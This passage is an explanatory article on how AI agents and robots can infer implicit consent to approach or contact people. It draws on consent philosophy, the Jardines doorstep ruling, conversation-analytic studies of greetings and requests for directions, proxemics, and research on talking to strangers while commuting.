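# How AI agents should infer implicit consent to be approached or contacted

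## What is implicit consent to be contacted?

Implicit consent to be contacted is unstated permission to speak or write to someone, inferred from conduct, relationship or setting. People rely on it constantly, as when they ask a stranger for the time, knock on a neighbour's door, or write to a professor whose address is on the department's web page. Robots in public places, software assistants that can start a conversation, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, including finding people and emailing them) now have to make the same inference, often with less information.

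A robot guide in a shopping centre detects on camera a shopper standing at the wall map, who may be lost or waiting for a friend. A phone assistant finds at 11.20 at night that an airline has cancelled its user's morning flight, but the user has never told it whether it may send messages at that hour. An agent helping its user research the history of a bridge finds a retired engineer's email address on a local history society's website. The engineer has never heard of the user. In these examples, the recipient is the person who would be contacted, and the user is the person an assistant or agent acts for. In the flight example, they are the same person.

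Most things that need consent can wait for an answer, as when a surgeon asks before cutting, but someone who asks "may I speak to you?" is already speaking. Unless the recipient said beforehand whether they accept contact, or a third party makes the introduction, the person making a first approach has to rely on something other than the recipient's answer.

### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

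Express consent is permission that a person gives in words or by a deliberate act such as ticking a box. A. John Simmons also counts a raised hand as express consent in *Consent* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). Laws call implicit consent "implied" or "inferred" consent. Philosophers more often write of "tacit" consent, and many of them use the term more strictly, to mean a real choice that a person makes by acting or staying silent when the choice is clear and unforced.

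Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, illustrates this with a board meeting. The chairman proposes to move the next meeting from Thursday to Tuesday, asks for objections, and hears none. The silent members have consented, and they now have to turn up on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions for reading silence in this way:

- The situation calls for consent, and the person knows it.
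- There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
- The person knows when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting does not cost the person dearly.

A chairman who asked objectors to cut off an arm would learn nothing from silence.

Nobody in the three cases has consented by this standard. The shopper has heard no proposal and may not know that a robot is there. The engineer deliberately let the society publish the address, but received no proposal from this user to accept or refuse. The phone's owner would come closer to consenting if the assistant had once asked whether to hold messages overnight, made it easy to say "yes", and received no reply.

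An agent usually has weaker evidence. Simmons distinguishes signs of consent, which people use to express an intention to consent, from three kinds of act that merely "imply consent". An act may reveal an attitude that would have led the person to agree if asked. It may be pointless unless the person is prepared to agree. Or it may bind the person as if they had agreed, as joining a baseball game binds a player to the umpire's calls. A shopper's frown at a map is at most evidence of the first kind. An address under the heading "press enquiries" is stronger evidence, since publishing it would be pointless for someone who didn't want enquiries from the press.

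"They would agree if asked" is hypothetical consent, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that most forms of it are consent at all. The entry excludes what fully rational people would accept and what real people would have accepted if pressed. It allows only what people would have agreed to had they been able, as when doctors treat someone who is unconscious. The sleeping traveller is fairly close to that patient, but the shopper and the engineer are able to answer. For them, "would agree if asked" is a prediction. It may be a good one, and an agent may have nothing better, but it supports contact by suggesting that contact will do some good, not by showing that the recipient has permitted it.

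Failure to object is an even weaker sign of consent, unless a convention gives it meaning. Medicine has such a convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, even critics of "presumed consent" concede that a patient who does not protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe has tacitly consented. But they call it fraudulent to presume consent where no convention makes silence a sign of it.

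An older debate about tacit consent concerns governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* recounts John Locke's seventeenth-century view that merely walking a country's highways gives tacit consent to its government. Simmons replies that people cannot consent without being aware of it, while the historian John Dunn reads Locke as requiring only that people be "not unwilling". Some philosophers still defend the looser idea. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, and *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) treats it as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that contrary evidence can rebut.

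Davis's version applies best to everyday approaches, where a turned back or a curt reply is enough to rebut the presumption. It works poorly for unanswered email, because someone who has not replied may never have seen the message. Silence after a first email is therefore not permission to send a second.

### A state of mind or a communicated act?

Philosophers also disagree about what consent is. Alexander (2014) argues in *The Ontology of Consent* that it is the mental state of waiving one's objection to an act. On this view, words and gestures are evidence of that state and affect how much to blame someone who acts on them, but they do not create consent. An agent therefore has to use evidence such as posture, past replies and a published address to estimate whether the recipient is willing. If it contacts someone who is unwilling, it has done so without consent, however good its evidence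 was.

The main rival is the behavioural view. As Renzo (2022) describes it in *Defective Normative Powers*, the person must form the mental state and also communicate it, or at least try to. A nod or an opened door can be enough in the right setting. On this view, a shopper who looks up and beckons has consented, but one who badly wants help and only stares at the map has not, because staring at a map is not a message to anybody. The agent therefore has to work out whether the conduct was meant for it and what people in that place take such conduct to mean.

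Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives behaviour more weight, and imagines a world without consent, where surgery on Arnold is permissible only if he stably and truly wants it. Arnold asks Beth to operate, but she might reasonably decline, because she would seriously wrong him if he were insincere or mistaken about his own wishes. Consent solves this by moving the risk to Arnold, but only if Beth can tell that he has given it. Bolinger concludes that communicative behaviour must ordinarily be sufficient for consent, even without a matching intention, and that this puts firm limits on which behaviours may count. Those limits matter a great deal for machines, because a designer who counted too many behaviours as consent could otherwise shift the risk of every misreading onto people who had merely walked past.

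Renzo takes a middle position, on which full consent requires one person to be willing and the other to be sensitive to that willingness. If the second person lacks that sensitivity, the consent is defective and they owe the first something, such as an apology or an explanation. On this view, an agent that wrote to a thousand strangers and happened to reach one who was glad to hear from it would have only defective consent from that person.

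The dispute is not close to settled. In *Consent as an act of commitment*, Goodin (2024) argues that consent consists of two acts, one inward and one outward. Builders of agents do not have to wait for the dispute to be resolved, since an agent sees only behaviour whichever theory is right. But the choice of theory affects what they should count as a mistake. If consent is a state of mind, the test is whether the recipient was in fact willing, whereas if it is a communicated act, the test is whether the recipient's conduct, fairly read, gave permission.

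Most of this literature concerns bodies and property, where people have clear rights. It is doubtful that anyone has a right not to be offered directions. In *The Scope of Consent*, Neil C. Manson gives the example of a vacant seat on a train. The person in the next seat may have no right to keep it empty, but politeness requires the newcomer to ask. Manson adds that refusing without good reason may also seem rude. A robot that gets a civil reply therefore learns little about whether its approach was welcome.

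### The doorstep licence

Custom can also grant a permission that no particular person has given. Lawyers call this an implied licence, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) examines the most familiar one, the licence to walk up to a stranger's front door. In 2006, two detectives took a drug-sniffing dog to Joelis Jardines's porch, where it signalled that it smelled narcotics. The police used that alert to get a warrant and found marijuana plants inside. The Court held 5–4 that the visit to the porch was itself a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. The decision depended on whether Jardines had implicitly permitted the detectives to be there.

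Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, began from the old rule that a door knocker invites callers of all kinds, including pedlars. Under the terms of that invitation, a visitor may come up the front path, knock promptly and wait briefly, but must then leave unless the occupant asks them to stay. Scalia observed that following these terms takes no legal training, since Girl Scouts and trick-or-treaters manage it without incident. The licence holds whether or not the householder likes the caller, and Scalia described a knock as "routine (even if sometimes unwelcome)".

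Scalia held that the visitor's purpose limits the licence, as does the place, so someone who may knock on the door may not explore the path with a metal detector. Justice Elena Kagan, concurring, imagined a stranger who stands on the porch without knocking and looks through the windows with very powerful binoculars. Her example is relevant to robots with good cameras and to agents that compile a profile of a stranger before writing, because customary permission to say hello does not obviously include permission to study someone first.

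Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, accepted the licence but denied that it depends on the visitor's purpose. He noted that postal workers and people delivering leaflets come to the door without intending to speak to anyone. Trespass law, he argued, has never distinguished welcome callers from unwelcome ones. It requires them to keep to the usual path, come at a reasonable hour and leave soon, and the detective, who was there for a minute or two, had done all three. Police may also lawfully knock and ask questions in the hope of gathering evidence, so Alito saw no way to distinguish that kind of visit from the detective's by purpose. The majority answered that the licence covers anyone who comes to try to talk to the occupant, whatever they hope to learn, but not someone who comes only to search.

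Alito's limits are easier to check, because an observer can see a path and read a clock. That is a real advantage with human callers, but it matters less with software agents, whose instructions are often written down, so an auditor can check what a message was for.

Even the limit on hours is vague. The UNC School of Government's *Does the Trespass Theory of the Fourth Amendment Limit the Scope of Knock and Talks?* notes that the Court never said how late is too late, and asks whether it matters that a light is on or that the officer knows the occupant stays up late. The assistant with news of a cancelled flight has the same difficulty. An active phone screen, like a lit window, suggests that the user is awake but doesn't show whether they want to hear from anyone.

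The custom of letting strangers knock on the front door is an imperfect model for email. *Jardines* concerns what police may do on private land, and the custom it relies on developed among callers who could visit only one house at a time. An agent can write to ten thousand people in an afternoon. Householders tolerate one child selling biscuits, but the same permission could become unbearable at that volume. This is one reason to look to anti-spam statutes as well as custom for limits on messages.

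### Scope and withdrawal

Consent always covers some things and not others. Manson divides its scope into who may act, what they may do and for how long. For contact, it is useful to ask who may make it, about what, by which channel and how often. By publishing an address, the engineer may invite a question about the bridge from one researcher without welcoming a sales pitch, a phone call to a number found elsewhere, or a weekly reminder.

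People leave most of these limits unsaid. Someone who agrees to a kiss does not add that the offer lapses if the other person first leaves for a week's holiday. Manson argues that shared background knowledge fills the gaps, along with a rule that anyone who wants something unusual should say so. This suggests that an agent may rely on ordinary expectations about contact, but that the further it plans to depart from them, the stronger its reason to seek express consent.

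Whether an unspoken limit counts depends on what consent is, which is disputed. Manson imagines a patient who agrees to a blood test but is secretly horrified by Scottish equipment, and the nurse uses a Scottish syringe. If consent is a state of mind, the nurse has wronged the patient, though perhaps blamelessly. If it is a communicated act, the nurse has done no wrong, because the patient could easily have mentioned the restriction and did not. A user who turned on flight alerts while privately assuming they would stop at bedtime is much like the patient, except that many people share the user's assumption, so a designer should have guessed it.

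Deception can also invalidate consent. The Routledge entry lists knowledge as one of the conditions for binding consent, along with intention, competence, voluntariness and acceptable content. If the engineer agrees to a long correspondence while wrongly believing that a person is writing the letters, and the truth would have mattered to them, their consent is in doubt.

People can also withdraw implicit consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that medical research recognises a right to withdraw at any point, even for people who gave full written consent at the start. A shopper who only paused at a map should be at least as free to withdraw. Since the shopper gave permission through conduct, conduct should also be enough to cancel it, and walking off mid-sentence does so as clearly as saying "no thanks".

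### Two errors and two permissions

An agent that infers consent can err by contacting someone who would rather not hear from it (unwanted contact) or by staying silent when the person would have been glad to hear from it (missed contact). Beth faces similar risks in Bolinger's story. If she operates, she may wrong Arnold. If she declines, she wrongs nobody, but Arnold goes without an operation that would probably have improved his life.

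| Recipient | Who authorises the contact | Unwanted contact | Missed contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper at the map | The centre's management | The robot interrupts someone who is waiting for a friend | A lost shopper gives up and goes home |
| User at night | The user | The phone wakes someone who could have rebooked at breakfast | The last seat on the next flight goes overnight |
| Retired engineer | The user researching the bridge | A stranger's message adds to an already full inbox | The engineer never gets to tell the story |

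People complain about interruptions, but the engineer who never received a letter doesn't know they missed one. A developer who counts only complaints will therefore overlook the cases where an agent should have made contact and didn't. How to weigh the two errors against each other is a separate question.

The table also separates the user's permission to send a message from the recipient's permission to be contacted, which are easily confused. A user who tells an agent to "email everyone who might know about the bridge" has authorised it to act in the user's name, but this doesn't make the engineer willing to receive the email. Manson explains that a person's consent can normally waive only the duties that others owe to that person. Parents can permit a doctor to treat their own young child, but not anyone else's. Similarly, users can waive their own objections to what an agent does with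 their name, account and time, but not the objections of the people it writes to.

Either permission can exist without the other. The engineer might be glad to hear about the research even though the user wanted to keep the project private, in which case the agent would have no authority to write. The permissions are also separate in the flight case, where one person can give both. The traveller asked the assistant to watch the flight but may not want to be woken about it.

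## How do people show that they are open to an approach?

People mostly show that they are open to an approach before anyone speaks, by where they look, which way they walk and whether they slow down. The sociologist Erving Goffman described many of these signals in *Behavior in Public Places* (1963), and researchers have since filmed and timed them with eye trackers.

Goffman observed that strangers in a street usually glance at each other for long enough to show that they have noticed, then look away. He called this civil inattention. Smith, in *Interaction in Public Places*, explains that it falls between two much harsher treatments. One is the "hate stare" that a white Southerner might give a black person. The other is behaving as if someone were not there, as passers-by often do when a homeless person asks them for money. Because civil inattention includes a glance, a brief look from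 a passer-by is no sign that they want to talk.

Goffman also proposed that acquaintances who meet need a reason not to engage with each other, while strangers need a reason to engage. A former colleague who walks straight past may have to explain it later, whereas a stranger needs to give a reason only when stopping to talk, and has to give it quickly. In *Encounters in public space*, De Stefani and Mondada (2018) later examined this rule using video recordings.

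### People who are open by role

Some people are open to strangers because of their work. As Smith recounts, Goffman noted that "stranger" usually means a fellow user of a public place, not a police officer or shop clerk, even one whom nobody present knows. Anyone may ask a clerk about the goods without apologising first. A mishap can also make someone briefly approachable, since a person who has just dropped a wallet would expect a passer-by to speak up.

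*Opening before closing* (Mondada, 2025) shows how sellers signal that they are ready for the next customer. At a railway ticket counter, a clerk finished serving two people, looked up at the next in line with a toss of the head and said "bonjour". The customer took this as a signal to go ahead, so she started her request while still walking to the counter, without returning the greeting. At a kiosk in Lugano, the seller looked up and greeted the next customer before closing the till on the last one's money, so the seller was available while still busy with the till.

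However, people on duty are not always ready to be approached. At a market stall in Basel during the Covid-19 pandemic, customers clearly had permission to buy something, but they waited a few steps away until the seller raised an arm and called them over.

Smith mainly criticizes Goffman for never explaining how people come to see someone as approachable. Smith thinks they do it by placing each other in categories on sight. The sociologists Lee and Watson, who filmed public places in Paris and Manchester, found people acting on categories such as "browser", "potential customer" and "next in line". A shopper at a wall map might be seen as "lost", which would invite an offer of help, or as "waiting for someone", which would not.

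People do not apply these categories fairly. Smith observes that the wary pedestrian in many of Goffman's examples is presumably a white, middle-class man. Carol Gardner analyzed women's diaries and showed how often men force unwanted attention on women in public places. Anne Rawls and Waverly Duck described people treating black Americans as out of place in a coffee shop, or in their own mother's front yard, and even calling the police on them. A machine that learned whom to approach by copying pedestrians could easily learn these habits too.

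### Why people usually answer

People generally feel obliged to respond when someone speaks to them. Goffman thought this was partly self-interest, since a stranger who calls out may be trying to tell them that they have dropped something or that the bridge ahead is out. He argued that people also owe it to others to be reachable. These others include absent people, who can receive a message only if someone present agrees to pass it on.

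The obligation to reply is useful to everybody, but it makes a reply poor evidence of welcome. Someone who says "yes?" to a stranger has shown that they heard and are being polite. They may not yet know what the stranger wants, so they can hardly have agreed to it. How people act is better evidence earlier, when they can still easily avoid the encounter without being rude, and later, when they know the reason for the approach and could leave.

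### Summons and answer

Emanuel Schegloff, one of the founders of conversation analysis (the close study of recorded talk), began by studying telephone calls in the 1960s. A ringing phone is a summons, and picking it up and speaking is the answer. Conversation analysts call the two an adjacency pair. Tilston (2021) explains in *Coordination processes in conversation* that once the first part of a pair occurs, people expect the second and notice if it is missing. A caller who gets no answer therefore notices the silence but cannot tell whether the other person is refusing the call, asleep or out.

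*How to Begin* (Pillet-Shore, 2018) ranks the ways visitors arrive at a door by how much they respect the occupant's territory. Visitors who knock and wait for an answer show the most deference, those who knock while already turning the handle show less, and those who walk straight in show the least. The knock can also indicate how well the visitor knows the occupant, since people seldom knock in a playful rhythm on a stranger's door. The customary licence to approach a front door, which the Supreme Court examined in *Jardines*, covers only visitors who knock and wait.

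*Pre-opening* (Hänggi and Schneerson, 2023), an encyclopedia entry on the term, describes how people begin face-to-face encounters in the open, where there is no bell to ring. In the pre-opening, the phase before the first word, each person watches what the other is doing and chooses the next move accordingly. They may catch the other's eye, toss their head, wave, or bring their path into line with the other's. They may also show that they are unavailable. People move from this phase into conversation through small adjustments, with no sharp boundary between the two.

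A phone call offers much less of this. The caller cannot see the other person before the phone rings, although Hänggi and Schneerson point out that the person called can use the displayed number to see who is calling and decide whether to answer. Someone who emails a stranger cannot see the recipient either, and the recipient cannot turn away until the message has arrived.

### The stages of a greeting

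In 1973, Adam Kendon and Andrew Ferber published a detailed description of how people greet each other, which later researchers still use. It has four main stages:

1. **Sighting.** One person catches the other's eye, or each sees the other.
2. **Distant salutation.** They exchange a wave, a toss of the head or a quick lift of the eyebrows.
3. **Approach.** One or both walk over.
4. **Close salutation.** They smile, nod, say hello, and perhaps shake hands or hug.

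Tilston describes the distant salutation, such as a wave, as giving clearance to approach. It also warns the other person that someone is coming. Even before that, people can test for willingness by matching their movements to the other person's, and wait to wave until they are fairly confident that the other will wave back. If no greeting follows, neither has to admit that one of them wanted to talk.

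An observer could most easily misread the approach, because people who want to meet often look away from each other during it. Kendon and Ferber noticed that people look away sharply when they are roughly ten feet (about three metres) apart. Hänggi and Schneerson give an example in which Anne is walking her dogs and comes across Lisa, an acquaintance. They look at each other while still too far apart to speak, and Anne then looks down. Lisa smiles, Anne tosses her head in reply, and they greet each other by first name. An observer who saw only Anne's lowered eyes could have concluded that she was avoiding Lisa.

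Tilston timed these stages in pairs of strangers at the University of Neuchâtel. The participants believed they had come to play Jenga for a study of visual perception. Both wore eye-tracking glasses. One waited in a room, the other came in, and an experimenter asked them to introduce themselves. Of the 84 pairs, 63 shook hands, and Tilston analysed those greetings frame by frame.

On average, the distant salutation came 2.5 seconds after the door opened. Mutual gaze began at 8.9 seconds, the close salutation at 9.0 and the grip of the handshake at 9.4, so these last three steps all began within about half a second. Before that, the participants mostly looked at other things. Over the whole greeting, men looked at the other person's face for 34% of the time and women for 27%.

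Half of the pairs did not complete the distant salutation in words. In 27 of the 62 pairs, only the person coming in spoke at that point, and the person waiting said nothing but went on to shake hands. Tilston concludes that these one-sided greetings worked as well as complete ones and that nobody seemed to take the silence as a snub. Longer mutual gaze was not associated with greater liking or rapport. The person waiting laughed more than the person coming in, which Tilston attributes to filling an awkward gap, so laughter at this stage does not necessarily mean enjoyment.

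Tilston, Holler and Bangerter (2025) report in *Opening social interactions* that people increasingly look at a partner's face as a greeting goes on, but partly turn their eyes away during the approach. The two people's voices tended to overlap in close greetings and have gaps between them in distant ones.

These timings come from people whom an experimenter had told to meet, and some of them wore shaded lenses that hid their eyes. The timings show how willing people coordinate a greeting, but not how to pick out a willing person from a crowd. For that purpose, they are mainly useful as a warning that silence and averted eyes do not necessarily mean unwillingness, since these participants were willing enough but were often silent and often looked away.

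### How a stranger asks the way

Requests for directions are a better test, because nobody has told the passer-by to cooperate. *Emergent focused interactions in public places* (Mondada, 2009) followed such encounters from the moment someone chose a person to ask, through their converging paths and first shared glance, to their first words. De Stefani and Mondada added detail from more than 30 requests that other researchers had filmed in a French town. Two women working with those researchers asked passers-by the way to a church.

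Nora and Blanche first had to agree on whom to ask, so the recordings captured reasoning that a lone pedestrian would do silently. Nora suggested that one lady would perhaps know. She said she could not tell whether a couple were from Montpellier, then proposed asking them anyway. In the exchanges that De Stefani and Mondada reproduce, the two women discuss whether people are likely to know the way, but never whether they look willing to stop, which they found out during the approach.

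At this stage the passer-by may not know that anyone has chosen them. De Stefani and Mondada note that one party can be monitoring the other, "or even surveilling" them, before the other is aware of it. This is harmless enough when two people scan a street for someone who looks helpful, but a robot could do it for hours while recording, which is closer to Justice Kagan's stranger with the binoculars.

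Nora and Blanche then turned toward the passer-by while they were still discussing the approach, sometimes mid-sentence. This gave the passer-by a first chance to notice them and steer away.

The first words were an "uh" or an apology, such as "excuse us" or "sorry madam", and contained no request. The passer-by had looked at the speaker by the end of these words, and the speaker continued only after that look. If the passer-by was slow to look, the speaker stretched out this opening until they did. In one exchange, a passer-by called Lea in the transcript looked up as Blanche finished saying "excuse us".

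The women then immediately gave their reason. They usually named the place first, as in "the Saint Roch church please", and then asked whether the person knew where it was. They often left out "hello" and never asked "how are you?". Harvey Sacks, another founder of conversation analysis, called this kind of opening a "ticket". The speaker admits having no ordinary right to start a conversation and gives a good reason for starting one anyway, as with "Excuse me, I'm lost".

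Passers-by typically stopped by the end of the request and turned their lower bodies toward the askers. By then the askers had their attention and could reasonably expect an answer. One passer-by, Lea, stopped walking as the asker, Blanche, said "please".

This sequence is considerate because each step asks very little of Lea. She glanced before she paused, and she had given only a few seconds by the time she knew what Blanche wanted. She could have left at any point. Blanche could watch how Lea responded to each step and stop if she seemed unwilling, so she did not need to judge Lea's willingness from across the street.

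In a less smooth encounter, Blanche stepped into the path of a couple, Mia and François, who were pushing a pushchair. François steered right around her, and Mia began to follow. Then both looked at Blanche. Mia stopped as Blanche finished her request, François stopped a little later, and they gave her directions. De Stefani and Mondada interpret François's swerve as avoiding a collision and describe Blanche's last step as obstructive.

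That step weakens the evidence that the couple were willing. People often stop because they want to listen, but they also stop because somebody is in their way, and Mia and François may have stopped for both reasons. A designer who counted every halted pedestrian as a success would reward a robot for blocking pavements. Blocking the pavement also inconveniences other pedestrians. A woman in a yellow coat, who had been overtaking Blanche, stopped when she found four people standing in front of her. She took a large step sideways between Blanche and Nora, and looked back several times as she walked away.

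One person in a couple can also give permission when the other doesn't. When Nora stopped Pascale and Pablo, both looked at her. Pascale turned to work out the route, while Pablo said he was not from there, shrugged and moved behind Pascale. From then on, only Pascale took part, and nobody treated Pablo's withdrawal as applying to her too.

De Stefani and Mondada set out to explain how such openings work, so they don't report how often passers-by refuse. The askers also wanted directions, which is about the most acceptable reason a stranger can offer, since helping takes very little effort and most people have needed directions themselves. A robot with a discount voucher could follow every step correctly and still have a much worse reason for stopping anyone.

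### When acquaintances meet

De Stefani and Mondada compared these requests with seven chance meetings between acquaintances, three on guided tours and four in a supermarket. Compared with the people making requests, acquaintances put far more emphasis on the greeting and far less on the reason for the approach. In the supermarket, Maria deliberately bumped her trolley into Gianna, a woman she knew, which a stranger would need a very good reason to do. Gianna turned, smiled and gave a drawn-out "ciao".

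Pillet-Shore found that people wait to see who is there before greeting them, then adjust how they sound to suit the relationship. Loud, drawn-out and high-pitched greetings show pleasure at the meeting, while short and quiet ones show at most neutrality. Tone of voice is therefore some evidence of welcome, but only for a listener who knows what is normal between those two people.

A relationship supports an approach only if the other person recognises it. A tour guide named Nina called out "salve", a greeting that suits both acquaintances and strangers, to a man she considered an acquaintance, whom the transcript calls Salvatore. He did not respond. She waved and tried the more familiar "ciao", and he answered flatly and held out his hand. When she asked how he was, he told her that he did not remember her. She gave her name, but he warmed to her only when she explained that she was a friend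 of Pina and Carmine. Until then, he had taken her for a stranger. Someone who writes to a person they once met at a conference can easily make the same mistake as Nina, and so can an agent that finds a name in its user's old correspondence.

### Refusing without a word

Passers-by are much less accommodating to people who want money or signatures. In *Adjusting step-by-step trajectories in public space*, Mondada (2022) studied activists seeking support for an environmental organisation, concentrating on people who turned them down. She was especially interested in the moments before anyone spoke, when the activist and the passer-by keep adjusting to each other's movements and their paths begin to converge or diverge. A passer-by who veers away as the activist approaches has already declined the request before the activist makes it.

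Mondada distinguishes passers-by who refuse to be approached from those who refuse the reason for the approach. People who curve away at a distance have declined the contact itself, perhaps because they have guessed its purpose or are late for a train. Someone who stops, listens and then declines to support the organisation has allowed a stranger to speak and turned down one request. It would be wrong to infer either that this person dislikes being spoken to or that they would welcome a second pitch. A system that recorded both outcomes as "no" would lose information it needs for its next decision.

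Refusing by moving aside is easy on both people, but only if the person approaching accepts it. A passer-by who shifts their path by a step doesn't have to be rude, and the activist loses only a few seconds. If the activist shifts too and keeps coming, the passer-by has to refuse again, more openly each time. Persistence therefore pushes people toward the point where Goffman's obligation to answer applies, and where their answer is the weakest evidence of what they want.

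People also refuse in advance. Goffman described "involvement shields", such as a newspaper held up on a train, which let people avoid interaction by looking occupied. Smith gives the present-day example of pedestrians who appear engrossed in their phones when they see charity workers ahead. The shield works partly because the worker may decide that breaking through it isn't worth the effort. Many people staring at a phone really are reading, but a charity worker should respond to them in the same way, since they don't want to be stopped either. The difference matters only when there is something the person would want to know. Someone reading a map on their phone, for example, might well be glad of directions.

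People can also discourage an approach by avoiding eye contact. Pillet-Shore notes that people may snub acquaintances this way, denying them an opening. Acquaintances need a reason not to engage, so avoiding their gaze is a stronger signal than avoiding the gaze of a stranger, who would expect it.

Friendlier partial refusals are common too. A guide named Giada was leading a school class through a Swiss city when a couple she knew got out of a car. One of them waved, she nodded, they exchanged "ciao", and she kept walking. De Stefani and Mondada treat this as a complete encounter, in which Giada acknowledged the relationship and showed that she was busy. By walking on, she made clear that her greeting did not give permission for a chat.

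### What eye contact can and cannot establish

Gaze comes up at nearly every stage, and there is some support for treating eye contact as the sign of consent. *Gaze detection as a social cue to initiate natural human-robot collaboration*, a paper on robots in assembly work, describes a study in which a researcher filmed 80 students, all strangers to each other, in a waiting room. When two of them began to talk, they had almost always made eye contact first.

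That finding is about how often conversations follow eye contact, however, and a robot would need to know how often eye contact leads to conversation. Suppose that ten conversations start in a waiting room, all after a shared glance, and that another 200 shared glances don't lead to conversation. Fewer than 5% of the glances (10 out of 210) then lead to conversation, even though every conversation began with one. These figures are invented, but civil inattention means that most public places will have many more glances than conversations.

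What happens before and after a glance can help observers interpret it. Caruana, Hechler and colleagues (2025), in *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent*, found that the timing of eye contact affects whether people take it as an attempt to communicate. Likewise, in the filmed requests for directions, Lea's look suggested that she was open to an approach because it came in response to "excuse us" and because she then stopped. How often observers misread such cues depends on the observer as well as the cue.

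### Distance

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall coined the term proxemics for the study of how people use and interpret the space between them. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), he divided that space into four zones:

| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to about 45 cm (18 inches) | Comforting, embracing, whispering |
| Personal | 45 cm to 1.2 m (1.5 to 4 feet) | Conversation between friends |
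| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m (4 to 12 feet) | Business and talk between people who are not close |
| Public | Beyond 3.6 m (12 feet) | Speaking to an audience |

In Kendon and Ferber's account, people turn their eyes away at about three metres, near the outer edge of the social zone. People therefore seem to look away at about the distance where a conversation with a stranger would become possible.

Hall based the zones largely on middle-class adults from the north-eastern United States and warned against applying them to everyone. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) covered a much broader sample of 8,943 people in 42 countries. Participants marked on a drawing of two figures how near a stranger, an acquaintance and a close friend or relative could comfortably come. Preferences varied a good deal between countries. Argentinians accepted strangers at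 the shortest distance, and Romanians wanted them furthest away. Preferences also varied with age, gender and, to some extent, local temperature. People may behave differently in a crowded shop than they do when marking a drawing.

Such figures are more useful for deciding how close to come than for judging whether someone is open to an approach. Tilston cites experiments in which people's skin conductance, a measure of arousal, changed when somebody came close, so an approach can be stressful before anyone speaks. That is a good reason to stop well short of a stranger. Engineers have used Hall's zones to decide how near a robot should come.

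But distance is a poor sign of whether a person wants to talk. Passengers on a packed train stand inside each other's intimate zone and ignore one another. Shoppers come within a metre of a robot because they want the milk next to it. Even a shrinking distance is ambiguous, since two people on a narrow pavement will come closer whether or not they are interested in each other. De Stefani and Mondada's askers watched for a change of course or pace in response to their own approach, which a measurement of distance at one moment cannot capture.

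### What each cue supports

Some of the cues below suggest willingness to be approached and others suggest reluctance, but each can also have an ordinary explanation unrelated to either.

| Cue | What it supports | Innocent alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A brief glance at the asker | The person has noticed someone there | Civil inattention toward a stranger |
| A look in response to "excuse me" | The person is ready to hear the reason | A reflex on hearing a voice nearby |
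| Eyes lowered as the asker comes closer | Reluctance to engage | The usual look away during a welcome approach |
| Slowing down or stopping | Attention to the asker | An obstacle, a shop window or a need to check the route |
| Veering away | Refusal of the approach | Avoiding a collision, or a turn the person meant to take anyway |
| Absorption in a phone or newspaper | A wish to be left alone | Passing the time, or looking up the very thing the asker could explain |
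| Standing close by | Very little without other cues | A crowd, a narrow passage or a different custom about distance |
| A uniform or a place behind a counter | Openness to questions about the job | A break, the end of a shift or another customer still to serve |
| A smile or a laugh | Goodwill toward the asker | Embarrassment, or a wish to fill a silence |
| No spoken reply to a greeting from across the room | Reluctance to talk | Waiting until the other person is near enough to answer comfortably |
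| A polite answer to the first words | The person heard and is listening | The ordinary obligation to respond |

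## How well do people judge whether others want contact?

People are rather bad at judging whether others want contact, and they make mistakes in both directions. They tend to expect strangers to be less willing to talk or help than they are. Yet men often see sexual interest in women who are only being friendly. People also agree to requests they do not feel free to refuse, so even a "yes" can mislead. These mistakes matter for AI agents because developers often train them on human judgements.

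### Talking to strangers on trains

In 2016, a passenger on the London Underground began handing out badges that read "Tube Chat?". A rival campaign responded with badges warning people not even to think about talking to the wearer. Either badge would have shown other passengers whether the wearer wanted to talk, which they usually have to guess.

Epley and Schroeder (2014), in *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude*, studied people's guesses about whether strangers want to talk, in ten experiments on trains and buses, in taxis and in waiting rooms. They asked some Chicago-area commuters to talk to a stranger, some to sit alone and some to travel as usual. Those who talked had the most pleasant journeys, but other commuters who only imagined the three options expected talking to be the least pleasant. Participants also thought that only about 40% of strangers would be willing to speak to them. According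 to Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study*, every stranger participants approached was willing.

The British Psychological Society pointed out that this may be specific to American cities. It also noted that the participants had one-off chats, while regular commuters may keep quiet for fear of getting stuck with the same person every day.

In *Hello, stranger?*, Schroeder, Lyons and Epley (2021) repeated the experiment with people commuting into and out of London. They recruited 466 commuters on station platforms, and 383 completed surveys before and after the journey. Participants rated their mood and journey from −3 to 3, where 0 meant the same as usual. Those told to talk averaged 0.89, compared with 0.35 for those told to sit alone and 0.41 for those who travelled as usual.

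Only part of the Chicago result held up in London. The Londoners who talked did have better journeys, but unlike the Chicago commuters, they had expected to. Schroeder and colleagues thought this might be because they had accidentally used an early draft of the instructions, which asked people to imagine having a conversation. The Chicago version had asked them to imagine trying to have one. They tested this explanation on another 148 commuters. Those who imagined succeeding predicted a rating of 1.00, and those who imagined only trying predicted 0.48. People seem to dread the approach more than the conversation. On average, these commuters guessed that 25% of passengers would be willing to talk to them.

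In the first London experiment, 78% of the people instructed to talk did so. This is the share of participants who had a conversation, not the share of strangers who accepted one, so comparing it with the 25% doesn't show that passengers are three times as willing as people think. Participants chose whom to approach and presumably passed over anyone who looked unpromising. Those who didn't have a conversation mostly described trouble finding someone to talk to, and did not report rejections. Also, 11% of the people assigned to talk had already dropped out on hearing the instruction, compared with 1% of those assigned to sit alone.

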